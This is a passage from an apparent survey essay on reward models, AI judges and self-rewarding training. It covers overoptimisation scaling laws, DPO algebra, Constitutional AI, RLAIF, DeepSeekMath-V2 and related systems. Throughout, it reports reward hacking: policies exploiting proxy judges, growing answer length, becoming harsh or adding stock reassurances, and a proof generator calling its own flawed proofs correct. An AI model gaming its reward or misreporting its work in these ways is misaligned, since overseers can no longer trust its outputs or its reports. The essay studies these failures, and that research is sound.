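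More comparisons help, but only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which the best achievable gain can't grow faster than roughly $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Letting the policy move further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, after which the number of comparisons limits the gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

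They checked the formula with a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

Both studies measure quality with another reward model instead of human judgments. Gao and colleagues based the gold model, the proxies and the policies on GPT-3, and they acknowledge that reward models may have correlated errors. If so, the proxies would have looked more reliable than they would have against human judgments. Aouad and colleagues partly address this problem by using a gold model from a different family, but they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train one.

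### Retraining the reward model

Aouad and colleagues assume that the engineers choose all the comparisons in advance. An obvious alternative is to stop from time to time, collect human judgements on what the policy now writes, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. If $k$ successive reward models each guide the policy over a distance of $d/k$, the total gain is

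$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

Retraining adds the last term. Using four reward models instead of one would add about $1.4\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues didn't test this calculation, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. In the calculation, retraining doesn't change $\alpha$, so on their account it wouldn't fix the part of the problem that comes from noise.

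Meta was already doing something similar in 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected human comparisons in weekly batches and trained two reward models on the growing total, one for helpfulness and one for safety. On test sets made from the chat model's own answers, they predicted human choices better than GPT-4 did, partly because only Meta's models had trained on data of this kind. Meta also treated reward model accuracy as one of the best indicators of the final chat model's quality. Every judgement still came from people, but the policy's output now influenced how the next policy would be graded. Wang and colleagues report later experiments by Wolf and others in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

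New human labels cost money, and retraining a whole reward model takes a lot of computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to avoid both, called R2M. The reward model receives the text of an answer along with the policy's hidden states, the internal activity from which the policy produced that text. A small added module picks out the useful parts of the hidden states and combines them with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The reward model relies on its own representation at the start of training, and the policy's hidden states gradually gain weight.

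After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt as a preferred and a rejected answer, without human judgment. It then trains the added module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that spreads the scores apart. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

The method raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 30.2% with a frozen reward model to 38.2%. It also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%. The win rate was only 26.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, and 31.8% when they left the hidden states out but kept updating the scoring layer. The policy's hidden states evidently contained information that helped to judge its answers.

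Of the systems in this section, R2M comes closest to fitting the functional-necessity argument, which holds that a learner has the best available version of the concepts its evaluator needs. Its reward model and policy are also much less separate than InstructGPT's, because the reward model changes during training, learns from its own rankings, and bases its scores partly on the policy's current state. The policy might be able to influence the reward model through its hidden states as well as its answers, although Huang and colleagues report no sign of this. Their chat experiment was fairly short, at 51,200 sampled answers, and they didn't compare R2M with a larger independent reward model. Larger reward models did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so one might have achieved the same improvement without using the policy's hidden states.

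### Retraining can also make things worse

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, September 2026) studies reward models for a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Its reward model is a small scoring head that uses the generator's internal features partway through generation, which takes much less computation than scoring finished videos. The head has its own weights, but the network beneath it is the generator itself, so training the generator can also change the head's input.

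In the first run, the generator trained against a frozen reward head. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a standard measure of motion in the videos fell from 68.06 to 27.78. Image quality also fell, but less sharply. By step 500, the head gave generated videos higher scores than real ones. Throughout this run, an additional loss term pulled the generator towards real videos. Without it, the pictures began to blur by step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

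Next, Su and colleagues kept retraining the head on the generator's latest output. Motion improved for a while and then fell even lower than in the frozen run, leaving videos that hardly moved. Their full method, CoRe, also keeps retraining the head, typically five to ten times for each update to the generator, but ties the process to real videos. It trains the head to rank real videos that people preferred above real videos that they didn't. The generator's reward loss drops to zero once the generated video scores as high as a matching real one, and a further term keeps the internal features of the two videos close together.

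| Training | Step | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| Frozen reward | 1,000 | 27.78 | 64.23 |
| Frozen reward, another run | 500 | 67.06 | 60.01 |
| Retrained reward, no ties to real videos, faster learning | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 |
| Retrained reward, no ties to real videos, slower learning | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 |

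The second frozen run kept its motion but lost image quality, so hacking the same kind of reward can do different kinds of damage. CoRe's figures aren't entirely settled. An appendix gives motion scores of 81.9 and 84.7 for two versions of the method at step 600, though both are still far above 16.67. Image quality also fell under CoRe.

Wang and colleagues had described this danger in their survey a few months earlier. A policy can exploit the blind spots of a frozen evaluator. If the evaluator keeps adapting to the policy, the two can develop the same blind spots, and the reward then doesn't reflect the problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that the loop needs outside preference data. The video experiments fit this conclusion, since retraining worked only once real videos and human preferences constrained both the evaluator and the policy.

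The results therefore partly support the step from learned concepts to an evaluator that changes along with the learner. On open-ended tasks, a frozen reward model does become less reliable as the policy changes, and engineers do retrain it. But a retrained reward model can keep separate weights and learn only from human judgements, as Meta's did. The results show that the evaluator needs fresh information about what the policy is doing, but not that it has to be part of the policy.

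### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, eliminates the reward model. The algebra behind it might seem to prove that reward and policy were never really separate.

Start with the usual KL-penalised objective for a single prompt $x$, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the fixed reference policy. (Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the coefficient in the overoptimisation curves.)

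$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, but it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

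$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The weights are $0.5e$ and $0.5$, and the best policy chooses the first answer 73% of the time. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, it chooses the first answer 88% of the time.

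The formula also works backwards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the rearrangement, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores. The term therefore cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trained the policy $\pi_\theta$ on it directly:

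$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $h_\theta(y)$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give to answer $y$. For each pair of answers, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline. This method needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues reported that it performed as well as or better than PPO, with almost no tuning.

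For a given reference policy and $\beta$, the identity expresses reward and policy in terms of each other. Any policy that gives some probability to every answer the reference might produce is the best policy for some reward, and the two policies' probabilities determine that reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The paper's subtitle therefore describes a language model as "secretly a reward model".

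This result is weaker than it sounds. The algebra works for any reward, so recovering a reward from a policy doesn't show where the reward came from. If a calculator scores a model's arithmetic and training reaches the optimum, one can recover the calculator's scores from the model's probabilities, but the calculator is still a separate machine.

In DPO, the reward comes from human comparisons. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as a more direct use of human preference data. If people make all their choices before training begins, no update to the policy can change them, and DPO passes the source test as clearly as InstructGPT does. But the policy's weights also hold an implied reward, so in that sense DPO fails the test of shared weights. However, the engineers merged reward and policy to simplify the pipeline, and we would also expect this kind of merger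 under the kludge reading.

Overoptimisation persisted after the separate reward model was removed. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open whether a slight decline in one of its results was an example. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the curve $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ also fitted DPO and similar methods. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, so this result, too, relies on one model to evaluate another. Still, the policy seems to go wrong in much the same way whether the errors are in a separate reward model or in the policy's own weights.

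## AI judges, and production models that grade their own training outputs

A reward model trained on human comparisons needs new comparisons as the policy changes, and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. Many engineers now use an AI judge, a language model that reads an output and grades it, often after writing out some reasoning. A model that can write an answer can usually grade one too, so engineers can use a single model as both policy and evaluator. The first well-known systems with AI judges didn't use the same model for both.

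### Labels from written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people which answers were harmful. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, but for harmlessness the researchers wrote 16 short principles. Under one of them, the better answer is the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

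In the first stage, a model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful content. It then criticised its own answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers to get the starting policy.

In the second stage, the starting policy generated two answers to each prompt. A different model, usually one with only pretraining, received both answers and a principle, and chose between (A) and (B). Its probabilities for (A) and (B) became the label. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it to train the policy.

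The AI judge labelled a dataset once, and the researchers trained a separate network to reproduce those labels. The judge itself never graded the policy during reinforcement learning. On the five tests, the resulting setup looks much like InstructGPT's, with a frozen reward model from the same family of pretrained models as the policy.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants as more harmless than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favours the AI labels, though, because the people who supplied the older human labels had often rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the new tests were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question.

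The policy could still hack this reward. After too much training it became overly harsh, or added stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for. In a variant where the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it usually committed to one answer with a probability close to 0 or 1. Training on these probabilities taught the policy to give more extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues limited the recorded values to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.97 corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.97/0.03) \approx 3.5$ points between two answers, and a label of 0.6 to a gap of only $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$.

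### A judge from the same checkpoint

Anthropic's experiment didn't isolate the effect of replacing people with a model, since it mixed labels from both. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google more directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy was the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the judge was at first the largest. To counter the judge's tendency to favour whichever answer came first, the researchers showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

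They then tried a judge the same size as the policy. They also tried removing the reward model and having the judge score every answer directly during the policy's training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the trained policy's output to that of the fine-tuned model it started from.

| Source of the reward | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human labels | 73% | 64% |
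| Reward model trained on the large judge's labels | 71% | 63% |
| Reward model trained on the small judge's labels | 68% | – |
| Small judge scoring directly | 74% | 66% |

People who compared summaries from the first two policies preferred each equally often. The researchers estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The small judge agreed with human preferences about summaries only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the large one and 50% for random guessing. Yet the difference between the two resulting policies, 68% against 71%, could be chance. Perhaps many of the small judge's errors were random and partly cancelled out when a reward model learned from thousands of labels.

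For direct scoring, the researchers asked the judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10 and used its probability for each rating, $P(i \mid y,x)$, to calculate an average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y,x)$$

They then rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. A judge that gives equal probability to 6 and 8 produces a score of 7, which becomes about 0.33 if the rescaling is linear.

People preferred summaries produced by training with direct scoring to those produced by training with the small judge's distilled reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because distillation may lose some of the judge's knowledge, and because direct scoring avoids a stale reward model.

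In the dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. This setup matches the invented essay writer from the five tests, which is graded by a frozen copy of its starting model. The policy still improved, so the starting model evidently recognised good answers more reliably than it wrote them. The improvement came without updating the judge alongside the policy, which counts against the last step of the functional-necessity argument, at least for small models and short training runs.

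### Turning a judgement into a number

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, says on its Kimi website that it needed AI judges because a program can mark maths and competition coding but not a research report. Training only on tasks a program can mark would leave out much of what people use chatbots for.

Asking a judge for a single overall grade leaves it to decide what matters. A rubric, which is a list of criteria, takes some of that decision away from it. Suppose a rubric for research reports has three criteria with weights $w_i$. The report must answer the question (weight 5), give a source for every figure (3), and stay under 2,000 words (2). If $v_i$ is 1 when the report meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, a simple reward is

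$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A report that meets the first two criteria but is too long gets 0.8. A program can count the words, but the judge still has to decide whether the report answers the question. With a rubric, the standard therefore comes from outside the model, but the model still decides whether the report meets it.

Engineers can also narrow what the judge considers. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) gives a judge the record of an agent's actions and one criterion, and permits three verdicts: satisfied, violated or not applicable. The judge must not guess whether the agent succeeded at its task, and it must support every finding of a violation with an exact quotation of the offending action, which is much easier for a person to check than an overall impression.

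### Judges that favour their own kind

A judge and a policy with a shared origin may favor the same kinds of output and miss the same errors. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied this with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. The models could also recognize their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to improve this ability, the bias grew roughly in proportion, which suggests that familiarity is part of the cause.

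The bias can also pass from one model to another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained student models on text from a larger model and then used related models as judges. The judges favoured students whose training text came from the same model as the judge, a model the judge was descended from, or another model in its family. Such a judge can make a training method look better than it is, even if the judge was not used in the student's training.

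These studies measured bias between the outputs of different models. In reinforcement learning, the judge usually compares several answers from one policy, and many current algorithms subtract the average score for the prompt. Suppose the score of answer $i$ is $r_i = q_i + b + c\,t_i$, where $q_i$ is its quality, $b$ is a fixed bonus for the policy's own writing, and $t_i$ measures how typical the answer is of the judge's style. Subtracting the averages gives

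$$r_i - \bar{r} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + c\,(t_i - \bar{t})$$

The fixed bonus is gone, but the policy still gets extra reward for its most typical answers, so training could narrow its style without improving quality. A judge from another company would also have preferences, but they would be less likely to match the policy's.

### Kimi K2

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, learned from both kinds of task. For maths, logic and programming, the reward came mostly from known answers and test suites. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 wrote several answers, and K2 in the role of judge compared them in pairs. (Moonshot calls the judge a critic, though it isn't a value estimate.)

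The judge used three sets of rubrics. One described the general values that Moonshot wanted its assistant to have, another was meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot could make some criteria mandatory, but otherwise the judge could weigh the rubrics against its existing preferences. Its rankings therefore partly reflected those preferences, even when people had written the whole rubric.

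Before reinforcement learning began, Moonshot used a mixture of public and in-house preference data to train K2 as a judge. It then kept updating the judge while the policy trained, using the policy's latest attempts at checkable tasks. For example, if K2 writes two solutions to an equation and a program finds that only the second is correct, the judge can learn from that result to rank the second one higher. Moonshot hopes that a judge corrected in this way will also get better at judging work that no program can check.

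The checkable tasks play roughly the same role for K2 as real videos did for the video generator in CoRe. But CoRe also graded videos, while K2's judge is corrected on equations and code and has to apply those corrections to stories. The corrections might teach it to notice a contradiction in a plot, but they are unlikely to stop it from favouring flattery, since flattery doesn't affect whether an equation is right. Moonshot attributes improvements in creative writing and in understanding users to the whole arrangement, so it is unclear how much the updates to the judge contributed.

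### A generator that grades its own proofs

Mathematical proofs are in between. A proof is either valid or not, but one written in ordinary language has no final number for a program to compare with an answer key, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier model to check proofs and used it as the reward for a second model, the generator, that wrote them.

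They collected 17,503 problems from contest websites and had a language model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and give it a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score was $s$, its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

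Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invented the errors on its list. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, and the meta-verifier's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But because they had trained the verifier to raise that score, it could have risen without any real improvement, as with the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before, which is more reassuring.

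When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and then assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Both models came from the same company's base model, so a shared origin can't fully explain the difference. The verifier had been trained specifically to find errors, while the generator had no training incentive yet to report its own.

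The researchers gave it one by rewarding the self-assessment too. If $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ rewards the self-assessment, a response in the right format earns

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

$R_Z$ is the closeness of the generator's own score to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. If the meta-verifier fully approves of the analysis, the possible rewards include these:

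| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator earns a small reward for admitting that its proof is hopeless and a much larger one for fixing it, so it does best by finding and repairing its own errors before it finishes. Its self-assessment earns reward only by matching the verifier's score, so it never replaces that score.

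### Doing without new human labels

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and the verifier needed harder training examples. Mathematicians first labelled these with the verifier's help, but Shao and colleagues later automated the work. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with the experts' judgments.

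The procedure works because it repeats the analysis. If one analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a particular error, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time ($0.9^{64}$). The meta-verifier's task is also easier than the verifier's, because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. But if the verifier has no chance of detecting an error, 64 analyses are no better than one, and the proof enters the training data labeled correct. New human labels are the obvious protection against that kind of error, but the last two rounds used none.

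Each round also began by recombining the two roles. The verifier was a separate network while the generator trained, but the generator had started from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier started from a model that combined both skills.

Some of the evidence that the method works comes from models related to the one being tested. In a comparison on 91 problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics, but its own final verifier did the grading. The same verifier measured how much proofs improved when the generator revised them up to seven times. The revisions might have helped even without the self-assessments. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on rewards for tool-using agents, cites earlier work in which prompting a model again could account for gains that researchers had credited to critique. That doesn't explain why the proofs that the generator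 rated highest were much better than average.

The competition results are stronger evidence, because mathematicians marked them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For these results the final generator both wrote and checked the proofs, with 64 analyses per proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. A single network can therefore judge its own work well enough to solve very hard problems, provided that a separate evaluator has first trained it to judge. (It had much less success with the hardest Olympiad problems.)

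### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek, the company behind DeepSeekMath-V2, had been using a general model to judge its own answers since at least 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0 on RewardBench, which tests how well models pick the better of two answers, while the best version of GPT-4o averaged 86.7. Taking the majority of six verdicts raised V3's average to 89.6. DeepSeek used V3 with voting to give feedback on the model's own answers to open-ended questions.

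In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases still provide the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For harder tasks, the policy network has replaced conventional reward models and grades its own attempts, using training data built around rubrics. Reinforcement learning also improves the grading directly, so the same weights learn to answer and to judge at the same time.

The claim covers only one stage of training. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and the self-grading happens there. The released model then learns from more than ten of these specialists. It writes its own responses and adjusts its probabilities to match theirs, by minimising

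$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. This stage replaced a round of mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for the previous version. The released model therefore takes its final lessons from other networks, and self-grading affects it only through what those networks learned.

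DeepSeek gives two reasons for merging the roles. First, grading can use the model's reasoning ability, which is supposed to make the scores more robust. Second, a small but varied set of human annotations is enough, because the model can generalise from them. The second reason is about the cost of annotation and is compatible with the kludge reading. The first is close to the fourth step of the functional-necessity argument, that the learner has the best available version of the concepts its evaluator needs.

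The description of the method gives no figures to support either reason. A useful experiment would train two specialists with the same rubrics and annotations, one judged by its current weights and the other by a frozen copy from the start of training. If human graders preferred the first specialist, and using a strong judge from another company didn't close the gap, that would be evidence that an evaluator has to change along with the learner. If the frozen copy worked just as well, the merger would look like a way to save on hardware and labelling. Google's small models improved with a frozen copy as the judge, but a specialist meant to go far beyond its starting point might become too capable for a frozen copy to judge well.

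### How the three systems score

| System and task | Source | Shared weights | Shared origin | Coupled updating | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, open-ended tasks | partly | unclear | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, proofs | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| DeepSeek-V4 specialists, hard-to-check tasks | partly | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |

K2 and V4 get "partly" for source because people supply rubrics and some preference labels, but the model grades each answer. K2's entry for shared weights is unclear because Moonshot describes the model as its own critic but also describes updating the critic, which could mean one set of weights or two copies. DeepSeekMath-V2 passes on source while the generator trains, though less convincingly in its last two rounds, when the verifier and meta-verifier produced the verifier's new labels. Its coupled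 updating happens between rounds.

All three pass on reach, because the policy affects its score only through the work it submits. Text meant to sway the judge counts as gaming the reward, and Moonshot's rubrics against reward hacking are a defence against such text. All three fail on shared origin, as InstructGPT did in 2022. The main change since then is coupled updating, and in V4 the policy and judge also share weights. The same companies still use answer keys and tests for checkable tasks, so reward and policy have merged only on tasks that had no external check to begin with.

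### Updating the judge between runs

Engineers can update an evaluator without letting it change while the policy is learning from it. *Reward Engine* treats the reward as software. Before using the reward, the method tests it on counterexamples, which are cases designed to expose wrong scores. It accepts a repair only if the new version still handles the earlier cases, much as programmers rerun old tests after fixing a bug. The reward then stays frozen while in use.

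*When the Critic Falls Behind* addresses the opposite concern, that a fixed rubric will stop being useful as the agent improves. It therefore revises the rubrics together with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The two approaches partly overlap, since engineers can still replace a frozen reward with a new version later. Updating in stages lets people examine each version before the policy can exploit it. Engineers can't freeze an evaluator that shares the policy's weights, like V4's, unless they first make a copy of it.

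## Self-rewarding language models

DeepSeek-V4's specialists grade their own attempts with the same weights that produced them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University proposed an early version of this idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024). They objected that the usual frozen reward model can't improve while the policy trains. They proposed a single model that writes answers, grades them and learns from the grades, so that the evaluator would improve along with the policy.

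They also expected each skill to improve the other. Grading an answer against written criteria is a way of following instructions, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also become a better judge.

### The loop

The experiment began with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and two sets of examples based on Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The first set contained 3,200 prompts with good human answers. The second contained 1,630 examples of judging, in which the model had to write a short justification and then a score out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The dataset had human rankings but no justifications or scores, so an earlier fine-tuned version of the model wrote them. The researchers kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human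 rankings.

After supervised training on both sets, each round of the loop had five steps:

1. A language model writes new prompts, with some of the human prompts as examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the prompt is dropped.
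5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the result is the current model for the next round.

For example, if the four answers score 4.67, 4, 3.33 and 2, the model trains on the first and last. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so it would treat a pair scoring 4.67 and 4.33 the same way.

The training loop still relied on outside models. In the main experiment, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the prompts in advance to save time. Anthropic's Claude 2 also compared successive checkpoints within each round to help the researchers decide when to stop training.

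The evaluator was also slightly out of date. The model graded all the answers for a round before it trained on any of them, so the policy learned from grades given by its own earlier version. The evaluator and policy therefore differed during each round and became the same model again at the end.

### Two rounds of self-given rewards

Yuan and colleagues ran three iterations. The first was the supervised training on human examples, and only the second and third used the model's own grades. The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, and how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

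| Model | New training data | Win rate | Agreement with people | Answer length (iteration 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | human answers | – | 65.1% | – |
| Iteration 1 | human answers and judging examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| Iteration 2 | 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Iteration 3 | 6,942 self-graded pairs | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

At the time, a score of 20.4% put the model ahead of Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4 on the same leaderboard, though it was trained on far less human data than companies normally used. All of these models are now long out of date.

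The judging improved in both self-graded rounds, although neither added new judging examples. This fits the prediction that the two skills would help each other. Most of the improvement, however, came from the judging examples based on human rankings, which raised agreement by 13.6 points. The two self-graded rounds together added 3.0. When the researchers left out the judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the right format, or gave almost everything a 4. The first self-graded round then produced only 541 usable pairs, and the resulting models improved much less.

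It is also unclear how much the better judging helped the policy. The researchers could have tested this by repeating the last round with the iteration 1 model as the judge, but they didn't. The win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first self-graded round and 5.1 in the second, so learning from a slightly better judge did not visibly speed up progress.

The method did little to improve mathematics and reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. The seed data contained few reasoning tasks, which may also have limited the gains.

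The growth in answer length makes the win rates harder to interpret, since AI judges tend to favour long answers. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, as GPT-4 did. This gives some support to the win rates, although people can favour long answers too. The researchers left open whether the model was hacking its own reward, and expected the improvement to level off eventually.

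### Training the judge as well

After the first iteration, this loop did not directly train the model's judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, in which the model evaluates its own judgements, so that training can improve the judging as well as the answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 also has a model that checks the judge's work, but that model learned from mathematicians' scores. If the policy, the judge and the judge's judge share weights, the extra role gives the model another chance to notice an error but adds no new outside information.

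Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the original loop with two smaller models from the Mistral 7B family. They used a newer version of AlpacaEval 2 that also reports a win rate corrected for answer length. For the stronger of the two models, the results were:

| Self-graded rounds | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
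|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate kept rising, but the length-corrected win rate fell after the first round, almost to its starting value. Most of the apparent improvement therefore seems to have come from longer responses. The same may not be true of the 70-billion-parameter model, which was probably a better judge to begin with.

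Zhou and colleagues also found that these models contained two conflicting evaluators, the written grade and the reward that DPO implies. The implied reward depends on how much more likely an answer has become relative to a reference model. In the weaker Mistral model, the two evaluators ranked the answers differently on 49.5% to 52.5% of new pairs, depending on the round.

Two coin flips would disagree just as often. If the written grade is right with probability $a$, the implied reward is right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, the rate of disagreement is

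$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b$$

If $a = 0.5$, this equals 0.5 for any $b$. The finding could therefore mean that the implied reward was fairly good and the written grades were useless. Results on RewardBench, a test with known preferences, give some evidence for this. The weaker model's written judgements were right only about half the time, and the stronger model's about 60% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the two evaluators. At each training step, both evaluators estimate the probability that one answer is better than the other. The penalty moves the estimates closer together and makes them more confident, since otherwise both could settle at 50%. DPO then trains only on pairs where the evaluators agree. The method also counteracts the preference for long answers and averages over four versions of the judging prompt.

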